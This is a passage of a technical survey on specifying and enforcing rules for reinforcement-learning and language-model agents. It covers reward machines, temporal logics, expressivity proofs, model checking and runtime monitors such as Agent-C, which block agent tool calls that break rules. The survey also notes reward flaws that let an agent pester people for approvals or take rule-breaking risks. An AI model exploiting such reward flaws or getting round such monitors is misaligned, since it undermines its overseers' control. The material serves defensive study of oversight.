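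If the labels are reliable, the automaton's state u can serve as the memory that makes the reward Markov. The combined process, with states (s, u), is called the product of the environment and the automaton. After each step, the automaton moves from u to u′ according to the label L(s, x, s′). A program can update u as the agent acts and give it to the agent along with s, without constructing the whole product in advance.

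Rewards then go on the automaton's transitions. To give the agent a reason to delete anything at all, suppose it earns +1 for a deletion with a live approval, −10 for the first deletion without one, and 0 for everything else. These are the scores for two sequences:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | a | o | d | a | d | |
| State afterwards | Live approval | Live approval | No live approval | Live approval | No live approval | |
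| Reward | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | **2** |
| **Event** | a | d | d | a | d | |
| State afterwards | Live approval | No live approval | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | |
| Reward | 0 | +1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | **−9** |

The last deletion in the second sequence has an approval but gets no reward, because the automaton never leaves "rule broken". Rewarding approved deletions also has a flaw, since the agent may pester people for permission to delete things that nobody needs to delete.

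Designers can also attach rewards to formulas directly. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, starts from a scheme in which each formula has a reward that the agent receives at every step where its trajectory so far satisfies the formula. The paper then distinguishes four conditions, depending on whether the formula is currently true or false and whether any continuation could change that, and a designer can give each condition its own reward. The deletion rule, for example, is temporarily true until the first unapproved deletion and permanently false afterwards.

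Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy for the product. Q-learning, for example, estimates Q(s, u, x), the highest expected return after taking action x in state s with the automaton in state u. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, u, x) ← Q(s, u, x) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, u′, x′) − Q(s, u, x)],

where r is the reward, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the next action x′. The only change from standard Q-learning is the extra u. If the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every combination and keeps trying all of them, it converges to an optimal policy.

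### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues call an automaton with a numerical reward on each transition a simple reward machine. In their general version, which developed from their 2018 paper, each machine state supplies a reward function of s, x and s′. The reward for an approved deletion could then depend on the file's size, for example.

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box that the agent has to explore. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so the agent can be given the program. If the program is written as a reward machine, the agent can learn from each real step as though the machine had been in any of its states.

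Suppose the agent deletes a file while it has a live approval. The agent knows how the environment responded, and it can look up what the machine would have done from each state:

| Machine state before the deletion | Reward | Machine state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Live approval (what really happened) | +1 | No live approval |
| No live approval | −10 | Rule broken |
| Rule broken | 0 | Rule broken |

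The method, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), feeds all three rows to the learning algorithm, so the agent can learn that an unapproved deletion carries a penalty of 10 without ever making such a deletion. The doughnut-shop agent with the exact counts got its extra training examples in much the same way.

This is valid only if the environment's response depends only on s and x. If the storage system silently blocked unapproved deletions and s didn't include that, the second row would describe something that couldn't happen. When the assumption holds, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy. Their earlier algorithm, QRM (2018), uses the same idea but learns a separate Q-function for each machine state. The two make identical updates when they store values in a table, but CRM is simpler to implement with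 neural networks because it needs only one Q-function.

Another of their methods splits the task into subtasks, each with the goal of moving the machine from one state to another. This can speed up learning but can also lead to worse behaviour. For example, an agent that has to bring coffee to an office will learn to go to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

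### Goals that never end

An LTLf automaton accepts or rejects a sequence when it ends, but some agents run indefinitely. Violations of the deletion rule can still be detected, because each one happens at a particular step. Suppose, however, that the agent should also keep cleaning up forever, which is the formula GF d on infinite sequences. After any finite number of steps, the agent could still succeed or fail.

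A Büchi automaton handles such goals by accepting any run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. An automaton for GF d needs only two states. It enters the accepting state after each deletion and leaves it after any other event.

Deterministic Büchi automata, which have exactly one next state for each event, can't express some LTL formulas, such as FG ¬d, "eventually stop deleting for good". A nondeterministic automaton can express this formula by guessing when the last deletion has happened, but in general the right guess may depend on future events that the agent can't foresee.

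Limit-deterministic Büchi automata solve this problem by allowing guesses only in an initial part of the run. For FG ¬d, the automaton starts in a state that ignores all events. At any time it may jump to an accepting state, where any further deletion means failure. During learning, the jump becomes an extra action, so the agent in effect chooses when to commit to no further deletions. These automata can express everything that nondeterministic Büchi automata can. Lidell and Piterman's translation builds them directly from formulas with past operators, whereas earlier methods needed an intermediate nondeterministic automaton. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) specifies continuing tasks with Büchi automata that are suitable for decision processes in the same way.

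### A faulty translation and its repair

Choosing the rewards is difficult even with the right automaton. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, one good and one bad in each pair. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often.

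Their translation gives a positive reward in good states, a negative reward in bad states and 0 elsewhere. The agent learns a separate policy for each pair. They state a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the learner will find such a policy for at least one pair, given a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed with two small counterexamples that this is false.

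In the first counterexample, an agent on a 2 by 2 grid must eventually stay in one of two goal cells and never enter a forbidden cell. From the start, the action "go" leads to the first goal cell with probability p and to the second with probability 1 − p. The agent can satisfy the formula with certainty by going once and then resting. But each goal cell has its own Rabin pair, and each pair's reward function rewards only staying in that pair's cell. An agent that lands in the other goal cell therefore leaves and risks entering the forbidden cell. With p = ½, both learned policies succeed only two-thirds of the time.

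The second counterexample needs only one pair. The agent has to visit certain cells infinitely often and avoid another cell. One action guarantees success, while another risks failure but can lead to more frequent visits. If the risk is small enough, the agent gets more reward by taking the risky action, because the rewards depend on how frequent the visits are, even though satisfying the formula does not.

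The deletion rewards have a similar weakness if the agent runs forever. Suppose one strategy safely makes an approved deletion every ten steps, and another makes one every two steps but has a 50% chance of breaking the rule near the start. The safe strategy averages a reward of 0.1 per step and the risky one 0.25, because a single penalty of 10 has no effect on a long-run average. With discounting, the risky strategy scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.97. Raising γ toward 1, the usual advice for long-term goals, therefore makes the agent less careful here.

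Hahn and colleagues fixed the translation by making the frequency of rewards irrelevant. They start with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and add one final state to the product. Each time the automaton makes an accepting transition, the run moves to the final state with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The agent tries to maximise its chance of ever reaching the final state.

A run that would make infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the final state with probability 1, however rare they are. A run that would make only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. With ζ = 0.99, this probability is about 10% for ten accepting transitions, and it falls towards 0 as ζ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues prove that for every ζ above some threshold, a strategy that maximises the chance of reaching the final state also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula.

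They tested the method on 21 small models with up to 122 states, including both counterexamples and the grid and traffic problems from Sadigh and colleagues. A model checker, a program with full knowledge of each model, confirmed the probabilities that the learner found. In one model, the learner must choose between a path that has many accepting transitions but ends in failure and a path that has none but ends in success. When ζ was too low, Q-learning couldn't distinguish the two paths and succeeded only half the time.

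The threshold depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed another translation, with rewards and discount factors based on the formula. But *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) argues that all earlier methods known to its authors may miss the optimal policy unless they are given a parameter that is generally unknown.

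That paper uses long-run average reward instead, and begins with an example in which Markov rewards fail. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit doesn't change the long-run average, so a car that visits once and then drives around forever gets the same average as a car that never visits. A reward machine solves this by tracking whether there have been no visits, one visit or more than one, and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, provided that the machine can read the environment's states and actions as well as the labels. It also gives an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit, although no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal one after a fixed number of samples.

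The same fix works for the deletion example. To make an endless run depend on keeping the rule, a designer can reward the agent for every step on which the rule is intact, instead of penalizing it once for a violation.

### Scoring by margin

LTL formulas are either true or false, so an agent that misses a deadline by a minute fails as completely as one that misses it by a day. Signal temporal logic (STL) can measure the degree to which a formula is satisfied or violated. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and its operators have time limits. For example, G[0,60](free ≥ 10) means that free disk space stays at or above 10 gigabytes for the next 60 minutes.

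Each formula has a robustness score, written ρ, which follows from a few rules:

- For an inequality such as free ≥ 10, ρ is the margin, free − 10.
- For ¬φ, ρ is the score of φ with the opposite sign.
- For φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of the two scores, and for φ ∨ ψ it is the larger.
- For "always" over a time interval, ρ is the lowest score in that interval, and for "eventually" it is the highest.

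A positive score means the formula is true, and a negative score means it is false. If the lowest free space during the hour is 10.5 gigabytes, the formula above has a robustness score of 0.5.

Measuring robustness adds nothing to the plain deletion rule, because an approval either exists or doesn't, but it helps when the rule has a time limit. Suppose each deletion must happen within 30 minutes of its approval, and an agent makes three deletions after 5, 12 and 28 minutes. The margins are 25, 18 and 2 minutes, so the robustness is 2, the smallest margin. If the third deletion came after 34 minutes, the robustness would be −4. Cutting that delay to 31 minutes would still break the rule, but it would raise the robustness to −1, so the agent could tell that it was improving.

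Because the score of "always" is a minimum, only the worst moment counts, so the agent in this example gets no credit for making its first two deletions sooner. If a formula requires both a time limit and a minimum amount of disk space, the score compares minutes with gigabytes, and changing the units can change which requirement determines the result. Weighted signal temporal logic lets a designer make some parts of a formula count more than others.

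Robustness also depends on history, because it is defined over a whole trajectory. To turn it into step rewards, a program can store the lowest margin so far and, after each deletion, reward the agent with the change in that minimum. In the first example, the rewards are 25, −7 and −16, which add up to 2. The program needs to store only one number, but it can take any value on a continuous scale, so a finite automaton can only store an approximation.

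## Which goals each approach can express

Researchers use the word "express" for three different jobs, and an approach can do one of them well and another badly:

- Classifying trajectories. For example, "a, d" keeps the deletion rule and "d, a" breaks it. Formulas and automata do this directly.
- Ordering trajectories. A run with one unapproved deletion is better than a run with five. Comparisons ask people for judgments of this kind.
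- Ordering policies. A policy can lead to many trajectories with different probabilities, so someone has to decide whether one certain violation is worse than a 10% chance of five.

An ordering of trajectories doesn't determine an ordering of policies. For example, one policy might always commit one violation, while another has a 10% chance of committing five and otherwise commits none. If the penalty is 1 for one violation and 5 for five, the second policy has an expected penalty of 0.5 and is the better choice. If the penalty for five violations is 50 instead, its expected penalty is 5 and it is the worse choice. Both sets of penalties rank the trajectories in the same order.

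### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined tasks in finite environments in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

The simplest example in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. The state is the agent's position, so there are four acceptable policies, one for each direction. If a Markov reward makes all four optimal, every direction is optimal in every cell, so an agent that zigzags is optimal too.

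*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the general condition for when a Markov reward can express a goal. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose only from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. "Pick a direction and stick to it" fails this condition because the choice in one cell restricts the choice in the next. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" also fails, because a reward that makes all three moves optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

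Tasks that no Markov reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no such reward. They also showed that linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and find one if it does.

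One of their counterexamples, a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, is less convincing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce. Under that definition, nobody can prefer one of these two policies to the other, because their outcomes are identical. The grid example doesn't have this weakness, since an agent that zigzags behaves visibly differently from one that goes straight.

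### Reward machines and LTL as rankings of policies

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. Under its definition, one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. Reward machines order policies by expected discounted reward, and LTL orders them by the probability of satisfying a formula.

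Reward machines and LTL formulas can express goals that Markov rewards can't. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, starting in either with equal probability, and should choose a different action in each. Ranking A-then-B above A-then-A requires a higher reward for B than for A in the second state, but ranking B-then-A above B-then-B requires a lower one, so no Markov reward can do both. A reward machine can track the previous action and reward a change, and an LTL formula can require that the two actions differ.

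Neither reward machines nor LTL can express everything the other can. Subramani and colleagues show that LTL can express something reward machines can't, using an environment with a start state and a trap. At each step, the agent moves to the trap with probability α and otherwise stays where it is. The LTL formula is "never enter the trap", evaluated on an endless run. If α is 0, the agent satisfies the formula with probability 1. For any positive α, the agent eventually enters the trap with probability 1, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. LTL therefore ranks α = 0 above all other values and ranks those values equally.

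No reward machine can produce this ranking, because expected discounted reward changes continuously with α. If α is tiny, the agent will almost certainly stay out of the trap during the early steps, and discounting makes the later steps nearly irrelevant. For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for every step that begins outside the trap, and γ is 0.99. Its expected discounted reward is 100 if α is 0 and about 99 if α is 0.0001. If all positive values of α tied, α = 0 would tie with them, because its expected reward is the limit of theirs as α approaches 0.

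Reward machines can express some goals that LTL can't. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces just one trajectory, which either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't. The formula can therefore sort such policies into at most two groups, so it can't rank three of them as best, middle and worst. A reward machine can do this by giving rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for three different actions.

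Both differences matter for the storage agent. On an endless run, LTL scores an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule at each step the same as one that breaks it immediately. It also scores an agent that breaks the rule once the same as one that never asks for approval. A discounted reward machine can distinguish the agents in each pair, but it can't treat every nonzero risk as equally unacceptable.

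An idealised reward model that could assign any number to any complete trajectory would express everything that reward machines and LTL can, but it still couldn't express every ordering of policies. For example, a manager might want at least a 50% chance of a particular result and not care about improving the chance beyond that. The model ranks policies by expected score, which changes linearly as probability shifts from one trajectory to another, so the score can't jump at 50% and stay flat on either side. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are intractable to optimise in general.

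Their results cover only stationary policies, which choose actions (possibly at random) from the current state alone. This is a serious restriction for history-dependent goals. Suppose the storage system has a single state, and the agent can ask for approval, delete something or do something else. A stationary policy then gives each action a fixed probability. If the probability of deleting is above 0, an endless run will eventually contain two deletions in a row, which breaks the rule. The obvious good policy, which alternates between asking and deleting, isn't stationary, so the comparison doesn't rank it.

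Subramani and colleagues point out that their negative results still hold when policies can depend on history, because a formalism that can't produce some ordering of the stationary policies can't produce any larger ordering that contains it. Reward machines and LTL therefore remain incomparable, but some of the positive results fail.

### Three versions of the deletion rule

The comparison comes out differently if the job is to classify trajectories. Small changes to the deletion rule are enough to show this.

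The basic rule, which requires an approval since the last deletion, has both an LTL formula and a three-state automaton.

Now suppose the company relaxes the rule, so that only every second deletion needs an approval, which has to come directly before it. An automaton needs four states:

| State | after a | after d | after o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next deletion is free | Next deletion is free | Approval needed | Next deletion is free |
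| Approval needed | Approval just given | Rule broken | Approval needed |
| Approval just given | Approval just given | Next deletion is free | Approval needed |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

LTL can't express this rule. If the block "a, d" is repeated n times and followed by one more d, the final deletion has no approval directly before it, so the sequence is acceptable only if n is even. But every LTL formula has some limit beyond which one more repetition of the same block never changes whether the sequence satisfies it. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) lists several equivalent descriptions of what LTL can define. One is the class of counter-free automata, in which repeating a block of events never makes the automaton cycle between different states. In the table above, repeating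 "a, d" makes the automaton alternate between "next deletion is free" and "approval needed".

A designer can get around this by changing the labelling function. If it emits d₁ for odd-numbered deletions and d₂ for even-numbered ones, the rule becomes G(d₂ → Y a). The labelling function then does the counting, so anyone who checks the formula also has to check the labelling code.

In the third version, deletions must never outnumber approvals. Approvals can accumulate, so "a, a, d, d" is acceptable. No finite automaton can enforce this rule on sequences of unlimited length. Suppose an automaton were in the same state after three approvals as after five. If four deletions followed, it would have to accept both sequences or reject both, although only the one with three approvals breaks the rule. Every number of unused approvals therefore needs its own state. LTL can't express the rule either,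 since every LTL formula on finite sequences has an equivalent finite automaton.

The problem disappears if episodes have a maximum length. In T steps, the number of unused approvals stays between 0 and T, so T + 2 states are enough: one for each number and one for "rule broken". That makes 102 states for 100 steps. (About half as many would do, because an agent with 50 unused approvals can't run out before the episode ends.)

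Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls reward machines strictly weaker than LTL because they can't express conditions on infinite sequences, such as "never stop deleting". On finite sequences the ranking is reversed, since finite automata can express everything that LTLf can, as well as rules like "every second deletion". Shao is right about judging whether an infinite sequence meets a goal, and this doesn't conflict with the finding of Subramani and colleagues, who compare rankings of policies.

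### A finite automaton for any reward

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a maximum episode length removes the limit for every reward, not just for counting. A finite reward automaton, which is a reward machine with finitely many possible rewards, can then exactly reproduce any history-dependent reward that takes finitely many values. If the reward is bounded but takes infinitely many values, then for any chosen error ε, some automaton stays within ε of it at every step.

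In the proof, each possible trajectory has its own chain of states, with the correct reward on each transition. The approximate version rounds the rewards to values spaced ε apart, so a smaller ε requires more reward values but no more states.

The automaton is therefore a lookup table for complete histories, and it can be enormous. Even if trajectories share states for as long as they are identical, the automaton needs a state for every sequence of up to T − 1 events. With three events, that makes (3ᵀ − 1)/2 states:

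| Steps per episode | Basic deletion rule | Deletions never outnumber approvals | One state per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 121 |
| 10 | 3 | 12 | 29,524 |
| 20 | 3 | 22 | 1,743,392,200 |

The theorem shows that finite memory is never an absolute obstacle in episodes of limited length. But an automaton that stores the entire history would be almost useless for learning, and nobody could read it. Whether an automaton is practical depends on how many histories can share a state.

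The theorem also covers only rewards that depend on the labels. If the labels indicate that the agent deleted something but not what it deleted, the automaton cannot distinguish deleting a tax record from deleting a temporary file, however many states it has. A neural reward model that takes raw states as input can in principle use any detail in them.

### What neural networks can represent

A recurrent network such as an LSTM can in principle imitate any finite automaton by storing the automaton's state in its hidden state. It can also count without a separate state for each number. An LSTM updates each memory cell by multiplying the old value by a number between 0 and 1 and adding a new value. If the multiplier is 1, a cell can add 1 for each approval and subtract 1 for each deletion. The agent breaks the third version of the rule when the total becomes negative.

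Researchers have long known that LSTMs can learn to count in this way. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) cites a 2001 paper on LSTMs that learned simple languages that finite automata cannot recognize. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) cites a 2019 paper by Suzgun, Belinkov and colleagues titled "LSTM networks can perform dynamic counting".

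However, training may produce a multiplier that is only close to 1. With a multiplier of 0.99, an approval from 100 steps ago contributes only 0.37 to the total. Such a network would count approvals fairly accurately in short clips but increasingly undercount them as clips get longer.

Transformers have no running memory of this kind. Each layer uses attention, which lets every position in the sequence collect information from other positions. Yang, Chiang and Angluin study a simplified class of transformers with hard attention, in which each attention operation reads exactly one position. With masking, a position can read only from one side, for example only from earlier events. The researchers prove that these masked transformers recognise exactly the languages that LTL defines, provided that a position can't attend to itself and the network gets no separate information about position numbers.

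The proof translates LTL formulas into transformers and back, through a small programming language. The main step is to match the operator "since" with an attention operation that finds the most recent position where some condition holds. For the deletion rule, each position looks for the latest earlier event that was an approval or a deletion. There is a live approval if that event was an approval. For the sequence "a, o, d, d", this gives:

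| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | a | o | d | d |
| Latest earlier a or d | none | a | a | d |
| Live approval before this step | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unapproved deletion | No | No | No | Yes |

One more attention operation checks whether an unapproved deletion occurred anywhere. The network doesn't have to get deeper as the sequence gets longer.

Because the equivalence is exact, no transformer in this class can recognise the "every second deletion" rule. Hard-attention transformers that are given position numbers can recognise some additional languages, but not this one, because they still can't compute parity (whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s). Replacing each 1 with "a, d" and each 0 with "o, o", then adding "o, d" at the end, gives a sequence that follows the rule exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a network that could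 check the rule could compute parity.

Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions and so makes it easy to compare totals. A position that gives equal weight to all events so far can compute the share of approvals minus the share of deletions, which is negative exactly when deletions outnumber approvals. Yang, Chiang and Angluin mention that some soft-attention transformers can compute parity, but that transformers don't learn to do so in practice.

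### What neural networks learn

Researchers usually test whether a network trained on short sequences also classifies longer ones correctly. This ability, called length generalisation, matters for reward models because people typically compare short clips, while agents may run for much longer.

C-RASP, a formal language, is currently the best predictor of whether transformers generalise to strings longer than those they were trained on. Its formulas can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, and can compare such counts. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) report that earlier work guarantees length generalisation for languages in C-RASP, and that experiments strongly suggest it fails for languages outside C-RASP. They worked out which regular languages belong to C-RASP, and their classification predicted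 transformers' results better than earlier ones did. In one experiment, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150 gave sharply different results on two languages with very similar automata.

C-RASP can express the third version of the deletion rule by requiring that the number of positions so far at which deletions outnumber approvals be zero. It can't express the second version because it can't count modulo two.

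More surprisingly, C-RASP can't express the basic rule either. Yang, Veseli and colleagues report that it can't express a flip-flop, a simple memory that one event switches on, another switches off and all others leave unchanged. The deletion rule contains a flip-flop. An approval switches the permission on, the pair "a, d" always leaves it off, and o changes nothing. Comparing totals doesn't work because two approvals in a row have the same effect as one. If the rule forbade asking twice in a row, approvals minus deletions would always have to be 0 or 1, and C-RASP could express it.

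This gives each formalism a different set of strengths:

| Version of the rule | LTL | Finite automaton | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval since the last deletion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval directly before every second deletion | No | Yes | No |
| Deletions never outnumber approvals | No | Only with a maximum length | Yes |

So a transformer can represent the basic rule, but it may still learn a version that fails on longer sequences. One possible reason is that, to find the latest approval or deletion, soft attention has to give that event much more weight than all the earlier ones combined. If its attention score is 5 higher than theirs, its weight is about 148 times as large as that of any one of them. It then gets 94% of the weight when there are 10 earlier approvals and deletions, but only 13% when there are 1,000.

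Limiting the length makes a goal expressible without making it practical, as with finite reward automata, and it doesn't guarantee that the rule is learnable. For any fixed k, parity is in C-RASP if the strings contain at most k 1s, yet transformers fail to generalise even when k is only 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. Their upper bound on the number of training examples grows exponentially with k for parity, but only polynomially for checking that there are more than k 1s. Transformers also generalised much better on the second task in their experiments.

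The transformers in these experiments were trained on formal languages with exact labels, so the results don't show how well a reward model would learn from human comparisons, which are less informative.

### Trade-offs and incomparable outcomes

Scores suit goals that are a matter of degree. Suppose a manager values each gigabyte of freed space at 1 point and each request for approval at −0.2. A run that frees 10 gigabytes with 5 requests scores 9, and one that frees 10.5 gigabytes with 20 requests scores 6.5. A plain LTL formula would need cutoffs, such as at least 8 gigabytes and at most 10 requests, and would treat all runs that meet them as equally good. Reward machines and weighted signal temporal logic also use numbers, so this advantage doesn't depend on learning.

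A single score can't represent two outcomes as incomparable. Suppose one run deletes old customer records, which protects privacy, and another keeps them, which helps auditors. A reviewer may be unable to say that either is better. If the runs were equal, a slightly improved version of the first, such as one that finishes a minute sooner, would be better than the second. But the reviewer may still be unable to choose, which would mean the original runs are incomparable rather than equal. No scores can fit these judgments, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

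The usual methods discard, rather than represent, a person's judgment that two options can't be compared. Christiano and colleagues left a pair of clips out of the training data if the person declined to compare them, but the reward model still ranked them. Abel and colleagues allow a task to leave some policies unranked, but they count a reward as expressing the task even if it ranks those policies arbitrarily. Subramani and colleagues require every objective to rank all policies, so their comparison of formalisms can't detect a failure to represent incomparable policies.

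Using several scores can leave two outcomes incomparable if one run counts as better only when it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Preference automata, which rank behaviour without assigning scores, can also leave pairs unranked.

A single score also has trouble with strict priorities, even though they rank all policies. Suppose a manager wants the lowest probability of an unapproved deletion, and cares about freed space only when two policies have the same probability. With a single score, any fixed penalty for breaking the rule lets a large enough gain in space outweigh a small enough increase in risk. Subramani and colleagues prove that some priority orderings of this kind cannot be represented by any assignment of one number to each policy. Two scores in a fixed order of importance represent them easily, but the agent then needs a learning algorithm that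 handles more than one score.

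## What can be checked before and during use

A designer who can express a goal may still write down the wrong one, and an agent may still break a rule that is right. For the deletion rule, there are four separate things to check:

- Is this the rule that the company actually wants?
- Can an agent keep this rule and all its other rules, and still do its job?
- Will this particular agent keep the rule in every situation?
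- Has the agent kept the rule so far in this run, and would its next action break it?

If the rule is a formula or an automaton, a program can often answer the last three questions, given enough information about the agent. A person has to answer the first, because the company's intentions aren't stored anywhere a program could read them, but programs can help.

### Checking the rule itself

A satisfiability check determines whether any sequence satisfies a formula. Suppose a manager wants to stop the agent from pestering people and adds a second rule, G(a → Y d), which allows an approval only directly after a deletion. The first deletion needs an earlier approval, which in turn needs an even earlier deletion, so the agent can never delete anything.

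The two rules pass a satisfiability check because "o, o, o" satisfies both. To reveal the problem, the designer also has to add F d, which requires at least one deletion. No sequence satisfies all three formulas. A useful check therefore has to include what the agent should achieve as well as what it must avoid.

To check whether an LTLf formula is satisfiable, a program builds an automaton from the formula and searches for a path from the start state to an accepting state. The search is fast, but the automaton may be huge. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that LTLf satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

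Comparing two automata helps with the question of intent. Suppose a colleague has written a simpler rule, under which each deletion needs some approval at any earlier time. A program can run both automata on the same events and look for a sequence on which their verdicts differ:

| Events so far | Deletion rule | Simpler rule | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | No live approval | Never approved | Yes |
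| a | Live approval | Approved | Yes |
| a, d | No live approval | Approved | Yes |
| a, d, d | Rule broken | Approved | No |

A manager can decide, without knowing formal logic, whether the agent may delete twice after one approval. If a program comparing two automata finds no difference, they agree on sequences of every length, although both could still be wrong.

Two deterministic automata with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states to search, so comparing them takes little compute. For nondeterministic automata, the comparison is PSPACE-complete. The same search works for two reward machines, except that the program looks for a pair of states in which the same event earns different rewards.

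### Checking an agent against the rule

Model checking needs a model of how the agent behaves. Here is a small one for the storage agent, with three states:

- Idle: the agent does other things (o) until the owner approves a deletion (a), which makes it ready.
- Ready: the agent sends a delete command (d) and then waits.
- Waiting: if a confirmation arrives (o), the agent becomes idle. If the wait times out (also o), it becomes ready again and retries.

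The model checker combines this model with the deletion automaton and explores every combination of states that they can reach. The fifth combination it reaches breaks the rule:

| Event | Agent afterwards | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Idle | No live approval |
| a | Ready | Live approval |
| d | Waiting | No live approval |
| o (time-out) | Ready | No live approval |
| d | Waiting | Rule broken |

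The output is the violating run "a, d, o, d", where o is the time-out. Ordinary testing could easily miss this violation. If 1 in 1,000 deletions times out, a test with 100 deletions has a 90% chance of missing the fault, but an agent that makes 1,000 deletions has a 63% chance of triggering it.

One repair makes the agent idle after a time-out, so it needs a new approval. Only three combinations are then reachable, and none breaks the rule. This proves that the modelled agent keeps the rule in runs of any length.

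Whether the original run was a real violation depends on what d means. If the labelling function emits d for every delete command, the retry is a second deletion. If it emits d only when a file disappears, and the first command failed, then the agent has deleted just once. Model checking can't establish which meaning the company intended.

The running time grows linearly with the size of the model but can grow exponentially with the length of an LTL formula. The model's size is usually the bigger problem, because each independent yes-or-no fact about the environment doubles the number of states. Twenty such facts give about a million states, and fifty give about 10¹⁵.

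### When the agent can run any program

Many language-model agents write and run their own code, so nobody can list their states in advance. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The safe stays shut if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying that the program is safe would mean proving the conjecture.

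Watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation of a prohibition, but no method can certify every program that never violates it. A program can run any computation first and violate the prohibition only if that computation finishes. A method that certified every safe program would therefore also identify every computation that never finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

A time limit makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) finds that the problem is PSPACE-complete for agents with bounded context, values and running time. It also shows that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Two storage agents that each delete one file after seeing the same approval would produce "a, d,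 d" (one approval, then two deletions).

These are worst-case results. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. A gatekeeper can also refuse programs it can't verify, but it will then reject some safe ones.

### Blocking violations as they happen

Monitoring a single run is much easier than predicting all possible runs. For the deletion rule, a monitor stores the automaton's current state and looks up one table entry per event. If it checks each action before the agent carries it out, it can also block violations, such as a deletion without a live approval.

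Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system of this kind called Agent-C. It controls an agent's tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Developers write rules with five basic predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition |
| Exists | Some call to a tool meets a condition |
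| Before | A call to one tool requires an earlier call to another |
| After | A call to one tool requires a later call to another |
| Seq | Two calls must happen in a given order |

The rules can also refer to call arguments, earlier outputs and stored data. In one example, the agent may look up an order only after an earlier call has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

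When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of past calls and translates the record and the rules into first-order logic. Z3, a program that tests whether such formulas can be true, then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After repeated failures, it records an error instead of making a call. Kamath and colleagues prove that calls passing this check never break the rules.

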